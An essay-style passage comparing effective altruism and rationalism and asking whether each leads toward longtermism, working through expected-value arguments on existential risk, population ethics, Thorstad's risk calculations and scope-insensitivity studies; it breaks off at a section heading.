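# Whether effective altruism and rationalism share a common pull toward longtermism

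## What the two movements seek and what longtermism claims

Effective altruism and the rationalist community are two overlapping social movements of the early twenty-first century. Effective altruists look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Rationalists (in a sense unrelated to Descartes) look for better ways to form beliefs and make decisions. Neither goal is specifically about the distant future, yet many people in both movements have come to hold longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Perhaps anyone who pursues either project carefully ends up a longtermist. Or perhaps the two groups just share friends and funders, or agree on less than they seem to. To tell these possibilities apart, we need fairly exact statements of what each movement seeks and what longtermists claim.

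### Effective altruism

The closest thing to an official definition of effective altruism comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found the movement. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then using the findings to try to improve the world.

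MacAskill does not make duty part of effective altruism. A donor who spends most of her income on herself and gives a small part to the charities she judges best is practicing effective altruism with that small part. This is one way he distinguishes the movement from utilitarianism, the moral theory that one ought always to produce the greatest total wellbeing. Effective altruists also need not think that only wellbeing matters, and the movement has a strong norm against reasoning that the end justifies the means.

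The definition includes a provisional view of what "good" means, which MacAskill calls "tentatively impartial and welfarist". It is welfarist because it treats doing good as promoting wellbeing, and impartial because it counts everyone's wellbeing equally. These two assumptions were less popular than the rest of the definition. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5% wanted to include them and 25% did not.

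MacAskill also states this impartiality formally. Suppose two possible worlds contain exactly the same people, finite in number. If each person in one world can be paired with a person in the other who has the same level of wellbeing, the two worlds are equally good. So a world where Ann's life goes very well and Bo's goes badly is exactly as good as one where they trade places. This holds even if Bo's life begins in the year 2500, so the condition rules out caring less about people because they are born later. But it covers only worlds with the same people in them. MacAskill deliberately leaves open whether a world with a trillion extra happy people is better than one without them. That question matters a great deal for longtermism, because the huge numbers in longtermist arguments come mostly from people who may or may not come to exist.

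Effective altruists are also "cause-neutral", meaning they are open in principle to working on any problem, whether malaria, factory farming or nuclear war. They don't have to limit themselves to problems that suit randomized trials. MacAskill's examples of questions that no such trial can answer include the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. Effective altruism defined this way allows a focus on the far future but does not require it.

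### The rationalist community

The rationalist movement formed around LessWrong, a website created by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The site's stated aims for its community are to hold true beliefs and to be effective at accomplishing its members' goals. Yudkowsky's *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009) calls the first epistemic rationality, defined as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and the second instrumental rationality, defined as systematically achieving one's values.

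Rationalists use probability theory as the mathematical standard for beliefs and decision theory as the standard for actions. People sometimes judge it more likely that Bill is an accountant who plays jazz than that Bill plays jazz. This must be wrong, because every jazz-playing accountant plays jazz. In general, for any claims A and B, P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Under decision theory, an agent should pick the option with the best results on average, by the agent's own ranking of results. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can do these calculations for most real problems, and much rationalist writing is about how people can come closer to doing them.

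The definition refers to "one's" values, whatever they are. Yudkowsky is clear that these can include the welfare of other people, and that "winning", his word for instrumental success, need not come at anyone's expense. But decision theory applies to any goals, so someone who cares only about her own family could be an excellent rationalist by this definition without being much of an effective altruist. If better reasoning leads people to longtermism, then, it does so together with a moral premise they got elsewhere.

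*Rationality community*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site, lists existential risk among the community's interests, along with cognitive bias and Bayesian epistemology (the theory of how to revise beliefs by the rules of probability). This describes the members accurately, but an interest in existential risk doesn't follow from their two aims, and how they came to have it is a good part of what needs explaining.

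### Longtermism, weak and strong

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then, he recalls in *'Longtermism'* (2019), the usual phrase was something like "people interested in x-risk reduction". He has since come to define longtermism as the view that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral ...". Strong longtermism holds that this is *the* key moral priority of our time.

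Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) note in *Essays on Longtermism* that familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty concern decades, or perhaps a century. Longtermists, by contrast, take seriously the idea that the right choice today may depend on its effects thousands or even millions of years from now.

MacAskill's original definition was the strong one. He weakened it because he guessed that most people would find the weak claim attractive, whereas even defenders of the strong claim find it unintuitive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, he said he was very confident of the weak form and less happy to defend the strong one in public. He also turned down a still weaker definition suggested by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, that longtermism is the view that an outcome has the same value whenever it occurs. Someone could accept that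 view and still think nobody today can do anything useful for the year 5000, and MacAskill wanted a word for people who think we should try.

The strong view has a precise version too. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, make two claims about the most important decisions that people face today. Any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. And any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. "The far future" begins at some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years after the decision. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is allowed, and which career to choose. They are judging options by their prospects, given what people know when they choose, and not by how things turn out. The claim is also purely comparative. Greaves and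 MacAskill don't think that the benefits available in the near future are small, only that those available in the far future are many times larger. (Neartermists, by contrast, give priority to people or animals alive now or soon.)

MacAskill's short case for longtermism has three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and we can make a difference to the world they live in. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* presents longtermism as the next step after civil rights and women's suffrage, according to a review in The Conversation. The first premise is moral, and it is weaker than it may look, because future people could matter without mattering as much as present people. The other two are empirical. Together, the three premises give decent support to the weak view. The strong view also requires comparing the good we can do for the far future with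 the good we can do now, and people usually make that comparison with expected value.

### Expected value

Expected value is an average over the things that might happen. List the possible outcomes of an action, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Greaves and MacAskill use a 2020 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that distributing bednets to protect people from malaria saves a life for around $4,000 on average. At that rate, a $100 donation saves an average of 0.025 lives, which means that forty donors giving $100 each would save one life on average.

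Suppose $4,000 could instead fund a project that has a one in a thousand chance of saving 5,000 people and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.001 × 5,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 5 lives, while the nets save one life for the same money. By expected value, the project is five times better, even though it will almost certainly fail.

The "one in a thousand" is a credence, somebody's degree of belief expressed as a probability, rather than a frequency counted over repeated trials. There is rarely anything better to go on for the far future. One can also accept the calculation and still refuse the gamble. Greaves and MacAskill say that their case would hold without ranking options by expected value, but they allow that a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities may be essential to it.

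### Existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk of something that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Survivors stuck forever in a very bad state would also count, but a disaster that humanity could recover from would not, however horrible. Bostrom's examples of recoverable disasters are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade.

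Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction is a catastrophe only if it happens early. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down.

Concern about existential risk is distinct from longtermism, although before 2017 people used more or less the same vocabulary for both. MacAskill points out that someone can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks that the risk of extinction this century is high, and that we could do a lot to lower it, has reason enough to work on it for the sake of people already alive. Someone else may care a great deal about the long run and work on political institutions, people's values or economic growth. So an effective altruist and a rationalist could give money to the same organisation, for the same stated purpose of preventing extinction, and disagree completely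 about how much the far future matters.

### Three ways to agree

Two climbers who turn back from the same mountain may look the same to someone watching them walk down, whatever their reasons. If one fears a storm and the other has run out of food, they share only a conclusion. If each has seen the pressure falling on a barometer, they also share a reason, and each would have turned back without the other. If a guide told both of them that a storm was coming, their agreement has a common source and is only as reliable as the guide.

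Two movements can come to share a belief in three ways, though the distinctions are messy. *Natural convergence* is agreement that each movement's own aims and methods would probably have produced without the other. *Coincidental convergence* depends on particular people, funding or events, and could easily not have happened. A *common cause* is a third factor that produces the belief in both movements, such as shared founders, or a temperament that draws people both to the movements and to arguments involving large numbers.

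These hypotheses lead one to expect different things:

| Where to look | Natural convergence | Coincidental convergence | Common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the movements had much contact | Each is already heading for the far future, by its own arguments | At least one shows little interest | The same people, or the same sort of people, already hold the belief in both |
| Members with no ties to the other movement | Hold the belief about as often as those with ties | Hold it much less often | Hold it if the third factor is present |
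| After a major funder or leader departs | The belief persists | The belief fades | Depends on whether that person was the cause |
| Other groups with similar aims | Tend to get there too | Mostly don't | Get there where the third factor is present |

None of these tests is conclusive. Movements lose members who dislike where they are going, so a survey can find broad agreement among those who remain even if no argument ever changed anyone's mind. The hypotheses can also be true together. A founder might have carried a good argument into both movements, and each might otherwise have found it on its own a few years later. The case for natural convergence therefore depends on whether the movements would probably still have agreed if they had had the same aims and methods but no contact. Nobody can rerun the history, so the evidence on this will always be indirect.

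Whether longtermism is true is a separate question from whether the two movements share a pull toward it. People sometimes come to a correct belief by accident, and two groups can make the same mistake independently.

There are three possible explanations for why effective altruists and rationalists seem to agree on longtermism. The first is that each movement's own aims and methods lead toward the far future, through effective giving for effective altruists and better reasoning for rationalists. The second is that the same people and donors brought the belief to both movements. The third is that their agreement is about preventing extinction, not the far future.

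## The route from effective giving to the far future

MacAskill once thought that doing the most good meant helping the world's poorest people, but he recalls in *What We Owe the Future* that others eventually persuaded him of longtermism. If effective giving itself pulls people toward the far future, he could have made that change while keeping his original aim of doing the most good. A donor can follow the same reasoning by disregarding where people live, then when they live, then counting the people who might live in the future, and finally comparing what her money can do for them with what it can do for people today.

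### From distant places to distant times

A donor in Toronto with $4,000 to give could spend it near home, or on bednets in Malawi that will save one life on average. A child who dies of malaria in Malawi loses as much as a child who dies in Toronto, so if the donor wants to help people as much as she can, distance gives her no reason to prefer the nearer child. She may well feel more for the child in Toronto, but that doesn't change how much good her money does.

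Now suppose she can pay to seal a canister of poison that would otherwise kill one child, and she learns that the leak would come in 300 years rather than next year. If she is just as sure that sealing it would work, it is hard to see why the date should matter when the distance didn't. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for caring less about people's welfare merely because it comes later. (Doubting whether the canister will still be there in 300 years is a different thing, and quite reasonable.)

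Even a slight time preference greatly reduces the weight of the far future. At 1% a year, a life saved 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life saved today. The weights of all future years sum to 100, so an endless future with a steady population would count for no more than a century at full weight. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They favor a rate of zero, as almost all moral philosophers do and as Henry Sidgwick did in the nineteenth century. Economists are more divided, with 38% of discounting specialists in one survey endorsing a zero rate.

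The donor next has to estimate how many people will live in the future. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity does too, with ten billion lives per century, there will be a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) more people, or more than 10,000 for everyone alive today. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a very cautious estimate, because it leaves out both space settlement and conscious computers. They put the number of lives in a settled Milky Way at 10³⁶. A donor who gives that future a probability of only 0.01% must add 10³² to her expected number of future people. Even a 50% chance of no future people at all would only halve the total. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they also run the argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

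### Bostrom on delay and extinction

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) contains an early calculation with numbers this large. Bostrom counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second's delay in settling these stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If the minds were simulated instead of biological, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

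It might seem to follow that a utilitarian should hurry technology along as fast as possible. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose the settled galaxies would stay usable for T years and produce the same value in each. A delay of D years then loses a fraction D/T of the total value. One percentage point less existential risk gains 1% of the total. The two are equal when

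D = 0.01 × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if a civilization could use only one billion of those years, raising the chance of settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. Nobody today could plausibly speed up or slow down space settlement by more than some decades. So for a utilitarian, almost any effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens.

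This calculation compares two ways of affecting the far future, but Bostrom doesn't estimate what either would cost. A donor choosing between safety and malaria nets also needs to know how much safety her money would buy.

### What $100 buys

In a 2021 working paper, Greaves and MacAskill compared donating to bed nets with spending to reduce extinction risk. They have since republished the argument as a chapter in a volume Greaves co-edited. They estimate that nets save 0.025 lives per $100. For extinction risk, they multiply the reduction that $100 buys by the expected number of future lives.

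Their most striking figures are for artificial intelligence. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. That gives

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

as the reduction in risk for $1 billion, or 10⁻¹² for each $100. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, a $100 donation does as much good as saving 100 people.

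"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction from a pandemic this century, and assumes that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce that risk by 1%. It uses a 1 in 150 million chance of a collision with an asteroid at least 10 km across. It assumes that such a collision would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, that $1.2 billion would be enough to find any such asteroid, and that advance warning would reduce the danger by 5%.

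| Use of $100 | Reduction in extinction risk | Lives, if 10¹⁴ to come | Lives, if 10¹⁸ to come | Lives, if 10²⁴ to come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid detection | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets (near-future lives only) | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

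In this table, the results are weaker where the evidence is better. Astronomers know fairly well how many large asteroids there are, and looking for the rest beats bednets only if the future is enormous. AI safety beats bednets in every column, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their AI figures, though they chose those figures to be very cautious. On those figures, the argument doesn't require an enormous future, because AI safety matches bednets at 25 billion future lives, or two and a half centuries' worth at ten billion per century.

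A skeptic can assume lower numbers. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion averts only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves the equivalent of 0.001 lives, even if 10¹⁴ people are still to come. The same $100 spent on bed nets would save far more. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they acknowledge that the point is contentious.

All of these figures are for the next dollar, at current levels of spending. According to the EA Forum post *Longtermism as Effective Altruism*, this is part of the view itself, because longtermist effective altruists fund whatever does the most good at the margin and would fund a near-term project if it came out ahead. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill pointed out that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and that it was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They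 are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best ways of helping the far future.

### What the definition leaves out

Effective altruists already accept some of what this argument needs. They want to do as much good as possible with what they give, and MacAskill's impartiality condition rules out discounting people for being born later. But several premises appear nowhere in his definition:

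- It is good to add happy people to the world, or else there is some way to help the far future that doesn't depend on this.
- What a donor achieves now can make a difference for a very long time.
- Humanity has a reasonable chance of a very long future if it gets through the present dangers.
- Donors should act on expected values even when the probabilities are very small and rest on judgment.

The last of these belongs to decision theory and needs a discussion of its own. The other three are about ethics and the facts.

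### Whether extra lives count

If everyone died tomorrow, eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. On a person-affecting view, it would not also be bad that 10¹⁴ others never got to live, because an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, and someone who never exists is not worse off. A contributor to an online discussion, *A definition of effective altruism*, argues that if the person doesn't exist, there is nobody for existence to be better for. The impartiality condition in MacAskill's *Defining effective altruism* leaves open whether this view is right, so a donor can count everyone's wellbeing equally and still give no weight to people who never exist.

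The table changes greatly if only the eight billion people now alive count. Giving $100 to AI safety then saves an expected 10⁻¹² × 8 billion = 0.008 lives, about a third as many as giving it to the nets. But the median AI researcher in a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite put the risk at 5% rather than 0.1%. If $1 billion still averted a hundredth of that larger risk, $100 would save an expected 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as the nets. So if extra lives have no value, the choice depends on ordinary disagreements about how large the risk is and how much money reduces it.

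Bostrom reached a similar view of the person-affecting case in 2003. Extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive now will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, he added, they might gain an astronomical amount. A person-affecting utilitarian would then want faster technology as well as safer technology, because people who die of old age before then miss out. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing and counts extra people as a gain, should always choose safety when the two conflict.

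The longtermist's main reply is to look for ways to help the far future that don't depend on how many people it contains. It is controversial whether adding worthwhile lives is good, as Southan (2022) notes in a summary of work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, but longtermists can instead try to improve the lives of a future population of roughly fixed size. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a dictator who uses superintelligent AI to take over the world and then hands power to an AI with the same ideology. Huge numbers of people might live under that regime for as long as civilization lasted. Preventing it would improve their lives without increasing the population.

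This reply answers many person-affecting views, but not the strictest ones. A policy that keeps the dictator out of power also changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. After a few generations, the two possible futures contain entirely different people, none of whom is better off than they would otherwise have been. "Wide" person-affecting views can still compare the futures by pairing members of the two populations and comparing their welfare, while "narrow" views treat the futures as incomparable. Greaves and MacAskill consider the narrow views implausible for this reason. Even if they are right, the donor has fewer options. Asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness, which work by keeping humanity in existence, lose most of their far-future value, so the argument depends almost entirely on AI.

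Average utilitarians have a different reason to resist. They judge a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, so they don't consider a larger population better in itself. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people, each with welfare 1. We can raise everyone to 2, or add new people with welfare 1.5. However many we add, the average stays below 1.5, so average utilitarians prefer to help the people already there.

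But the average is over everyone who ever lives, including past people and animals. Suppose there were 10¹³ past animals with welfare 0. Raising the welfare of the ten billion people from 1 to 2 brings the overall average to only about 0.002, while adding a trillion new people with welfare 1.5 brings it to about 0.14. So the average utilitarian now prefers adding the new people, as the total utilitarian already did.

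Tarsney and Thomas prove that this happens quite generally. As the background population grows, average utilitarianism and a range of egalitarian views come to agree with "additive" views, on which the value of a world is the sum of contributions from each individual. They also calculate how much of the present generation's welfare average utilitarians should give up to lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, if survival would mean 10¹⁷ future people with twice our average welfare. With no background population, the answer is about two billionths. With 10¹³ background individuals (a deliberately low count of past mammals, weighted for lifespan and brain size), it is about four millionths. With 10²⁰, closer to the number of vertebrates that have ever lived, it is 2%.

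Under average utilitarianism, the welfare of long-dead fish helps determine whether humanity ought to survive, which is odd. Average utilitarians could avoid this by ignoring everyone their choices can't affect, though Tarsney and Thomas reply that doing so abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. One could equally take the oddity as a reason to give up average utilitarianism. If future people would be worse off than the background average, the same reasoning counts against ensuring that they exist. The result doesn't help against person-affecting views, because it covers only theories that depend on how many individuals live at each level of welfare, regardless of who they are.

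### Whether effects last

Most of what people do has no predictable effect after a few centuries. If that were true of everything a donor could fund, the size of the future would be irrelevant to her choice. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world tend to last once reached. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time. Changing the probability of entering such a state therefore has an effect that doesn't fade as most do.

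A donor might help prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, but a war could still kill everyone 200 years later. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, includes such later events in the calculation. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would produce 10,000 extra quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year of life in full health). Research on preventing pandemics might avert an existential catastrophe, but later events outside anyone's present control can cancel the difference it made.

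A simplified version shows how much depends on the rate of these events. Suppose they come at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that the difference lasts for t years is e⁻ʳᵗ, and on average it lasts for 1/r years. Let the world have a steady ten billion people in good health, so that each year of survival is worth 10¹⁰ life years. On the AI figures from the table, $1 million lowers extinction risk by 10⁻⁸, and its expected benefit is

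10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰ × 1/r = 100/r life years

This is more than 10,000 if the difference lasts over 100 years on average. For pandemic spending, $1 million buys a reduction of about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the difference has to last about 500,000 years to reach the same figure.

If civilization spreads through space, later years are worth far more than earlier ones, and that growth can outpace the steady loss. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for donors who simply maximize expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends mostly on those tiny probabilities.

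A donor who doubts that any current project will have lasting effects could pay for research to find one that will, or invest the money until somebody finds one. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin put £1,000 each in trust for Boston and Philadelphia, and by 1990 the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. Greaves and MacAskill infer that a critic has to show that today's options are poor and also be nearly certain that nobody will find better ones.

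### Whether the danger passes

People who study extinction risk usually think extinction is quite likely. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a risk this high, if it persists, weakens rather than strengthens the case for lowering it.

Let each century of human life have value v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. Humanity gets the value of the present century if it survives this one, the value of the next if it survives both, and so on. The expected value of the future is

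v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 0.1% per century, this comes to 999 centuries' worth. With a risk of 20% it is only four.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. This raises the chance of survival by fr. Surviving is worth v for the present century plus v(1 − r)/r for those that follow, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

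fr × v/r = fv

If humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth, whether from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%, is worth a tenth of a century of human life. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century, because the survivors face the same risk in the next.

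Thorstad then makes more generous assumptions. If each century's value grows in proportion to the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value doesn't grow but the donor could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, she would gain five-ninths of a century's value.

This removes nearly all of the longtermist's advantage in the table above. With a constant 20% risk and ten billion lives per century, surviving the present century is worth 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, far fewer than 10²⁴. The $100 for AI safety is then worth 0.05 lives, down from a trillion. That is still twice as much as the nets, but the $100 for pandemic preparedness is worth about 0.00001 lives, or 1/2,500 as much as the nets.

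The obvious reply is that the danger may be temporary. Humanity has recently acquired the means to destroy itself and may learn to control them within a few centuries. Thorstad calculates how much this would help. He assumes that the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and then falls permanently. His table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

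| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply works if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. With two dangerous centuries and a 0.1% risk afterwards, $100 for AI safety is worth about 8 lives, over 300 times as much as the nets. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive it, and the gain is no larger than if the danger were permanent. Similarly, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend should spend heavily on surviving it, but if the danger lasts all year, she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

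Thorstad examines arguments that the period of danger will be short. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser and more united too vague to support a large enough fall in risk. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies spend more and more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, while most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. Safety research can also add dangers, since the means to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also send one toward it.

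Two forum replies object that Thorstad's conclusion requires too much certainty. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that it follows only if the probability of risk ever falling close to zero is also close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. A simple calculation supports the objection. Someone who is 99% sure that a 20% risk will last forever, but gives a 1% chance to the most favorable case in the table, should value a cut of one tenth at 0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is seventeen times its value if the risk were certain to last.

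This reply weakens the objection, but it restores far less than the original trillion lives, and most of that value depends on a possibility the donor herself thinks unlikely. Better evidence that the danger will end would help her more. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) finds the arguments for this too weak if they don't appeal to AI, and he leaves open whether advanced AI could end the danger by managing the other risks. So a donor who thinks extinction is a serious threat now, and expects a very long future if we avoid it, probably needs a view about what AI will do.

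### What effective altruists have to accept

Berkey (2020) observes in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* that effective altruism is both a philosophy and a social movement. People deciding which beliefs are essential to it therefore have to think partly about whom they want to include. A donor who accepts all of MacAskill's definition, including its provisional impartiality, can't dismiss people because they are far away or not yet born. If $100 could save one child today or two children in 2500, with equal certainty and with the same people existing either way, she has to save the two.

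An effective altruist doesn't have to think that extra happy people make the world better. Many of the movement's philosophers do lean that way. *A definition of effective altruism* suggests that Peter Singer, MacAskill, Greaves and Ord all accept or sympathize with total utilitarianism's view of population. But leading members can share an opinion without it being a condition of membership. She also doesn't have to believe that the period of danger is short, or that anyone's efforts now will matter in a million years. Those are factual questions, and the definition only requires her to answer them carefully.

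A donor can also ask for better evidence than longtermists can offer. One commenter on *Longtermism as Effective Altruism* says the movement's real division is between people who want firm empirical proof before they give and people who trust themselves to reason from present experience to things that don't yet exist. This commenter came to effective altruism for the rigorous studies of malaria nets. Such a donor could agree with longtermists about the moral worth of future people and still give nothing to longtermist causes.

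A donor who shares the aims of effective altruism is therefore led to compare bed nets with reducing extinction risk, but those aims don't determine which she should fund. Another movement with the same aims and no contact with effective altruism would probably have come across the argument eventually, and its members would probably have disagreed about it.

People who accept longtermism might not change much of what they do. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism concerns a few risks and a few kinds of choice, at present levels of spending. A donor who finds that case convincing has reason to fund work on AI or pandemics while it remains neglected. Once others have funded the best of that work, she might reasonably go back to buying malaria nets.

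## The route from better reasoning to the far future

Effective altruists aim to help others as much as they can, so an argument about trillions of future people bears directly on their goal. A rationalist, on Yudkowsky's definition, aims only to have true beliefs and to achieve whatever she values. The argument that rationalism also leads to longtermism depends on habits that rationalists teach one another. They put numbers on their uncertainty and distrust feelings that ignore the size of a problem. They are also inclined to accept a strange conclusion if they can't find a mistake in the argument for it. Anyone who reasons like this and cares even slightly about strangers may find it hard to limit that concern to people alive now.

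### Credences for things that happen once

Most rationalists are Bayesians, who are willing to put a credence on anything they are unsure about. That includes whether humanity will die out this century, even though nobody can measure the probability from repeated trials.

This leaves them a lot of freedom, but not complete freedom. Suppose someone is 60% sure that humanity will survive the century and also 60% sure that it won't. She should then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 to collect $1, whatever happens. To avoid this, her two credences must add up to 100%, but 99% and 1% meet that requirement as well as 50% and 50% do. Forecasters can narrow their credences further by checking their past forecasts, since about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should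 happen. That works for elections, but it is little help with human extinction, which has no track record.

A donor might decline to give any number for something so uncertain, but her choices imply one anyway. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of bednets saves 0.025 lives. Suppose she values all lives equally, thinks that 10¹⁴ of them are at stake, and still buys the nets. She is then acting as if $100 can't lower the risk of extinction by more than

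0.025 / 10¹⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶

She may be right about that. But it is a very confident view for someone who said she had no idea.

### Scope insensitivity

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays that became the rationalist community's founding texts. One of them, *Scope Insensitivity*, begins with an experiment about drowning birds.

Exxon paid for the study reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected a dispute over how much people value wildlife that they never see or use, which economists usually measured by asking them. The researchers approached adults in two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. They described ponds of waste oil in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico, where migrating ducks and geese land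 and drown, and asked for the most that each person's household would pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire netting. Each person saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, assigned at random.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl, as described | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | "much less than 1%" | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
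| 20,000 | "less than 1%" | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | "about 2%" | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

Each mean comes from a little over 280 answers, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. This surprised Desvousges, who had expected the survey to pass this test easily. In a companion experiment on oil spills, people also offered no more to limit the damage from all spills than from small ones alone.

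Yudkowsky gives two possible explanations and suspects both are partly right. People may picture one exhausted bird and pay according to how that makes them feel, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. Or they may be buying the satisfaction of having helped. He points to a similar pattern with human lives. In one study, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water raised the amount people would pay to remove it only from $3.78 to $15.23.

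There are more innocent explanations. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans doesn't have $1 million to save 100,000. Limited budgets are a good reason for offers not to rise a hundredfold, but a median offer of $25 could still have risen a lot. The wording of the questionnaire may matter more, since someone who looked at the percentages would have seen a tiny share of the birds in every version. And Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, noted in 2010 that shoppers can usually compare a large item with a small one, whereas these people saw only a single number.

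The economist Richard Carson argues in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that better surveys can generally avoid the problem. He counts more than 30 tests with independent samples, many more than critics of such surveys had acknowledged. He also rechecked another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which Toronto residents would supposedly pay only slightly more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than to clean up the lakes in one small area. Carson estimated from the original graph that they would pay 50% more. Newer work hasn't settled the matter. For *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2020), Lopes and Kipperberg asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their main results were ambiguous.

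So people can respond to numbers when a survey makes them vivid, but probably much less than proportionally. That shortfall may be enough to matter for longtermism, because nobody's feelings are likely to distinguish 10¹⁴ lives from 10¹⁸.

However, the bird study doesn't show which way to correct the mistake. A person could make her offers consistent by caring more about the large group or less about the small one. If $80 is right for 2,000 birds, she should pay $8,000 for 200,000. But if $88 is right for 200,000, then 88 cents is enough for 2,000. Someone who wouldn't pay anything for any number of birds is already consistent.

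### "Shut up and multiply"

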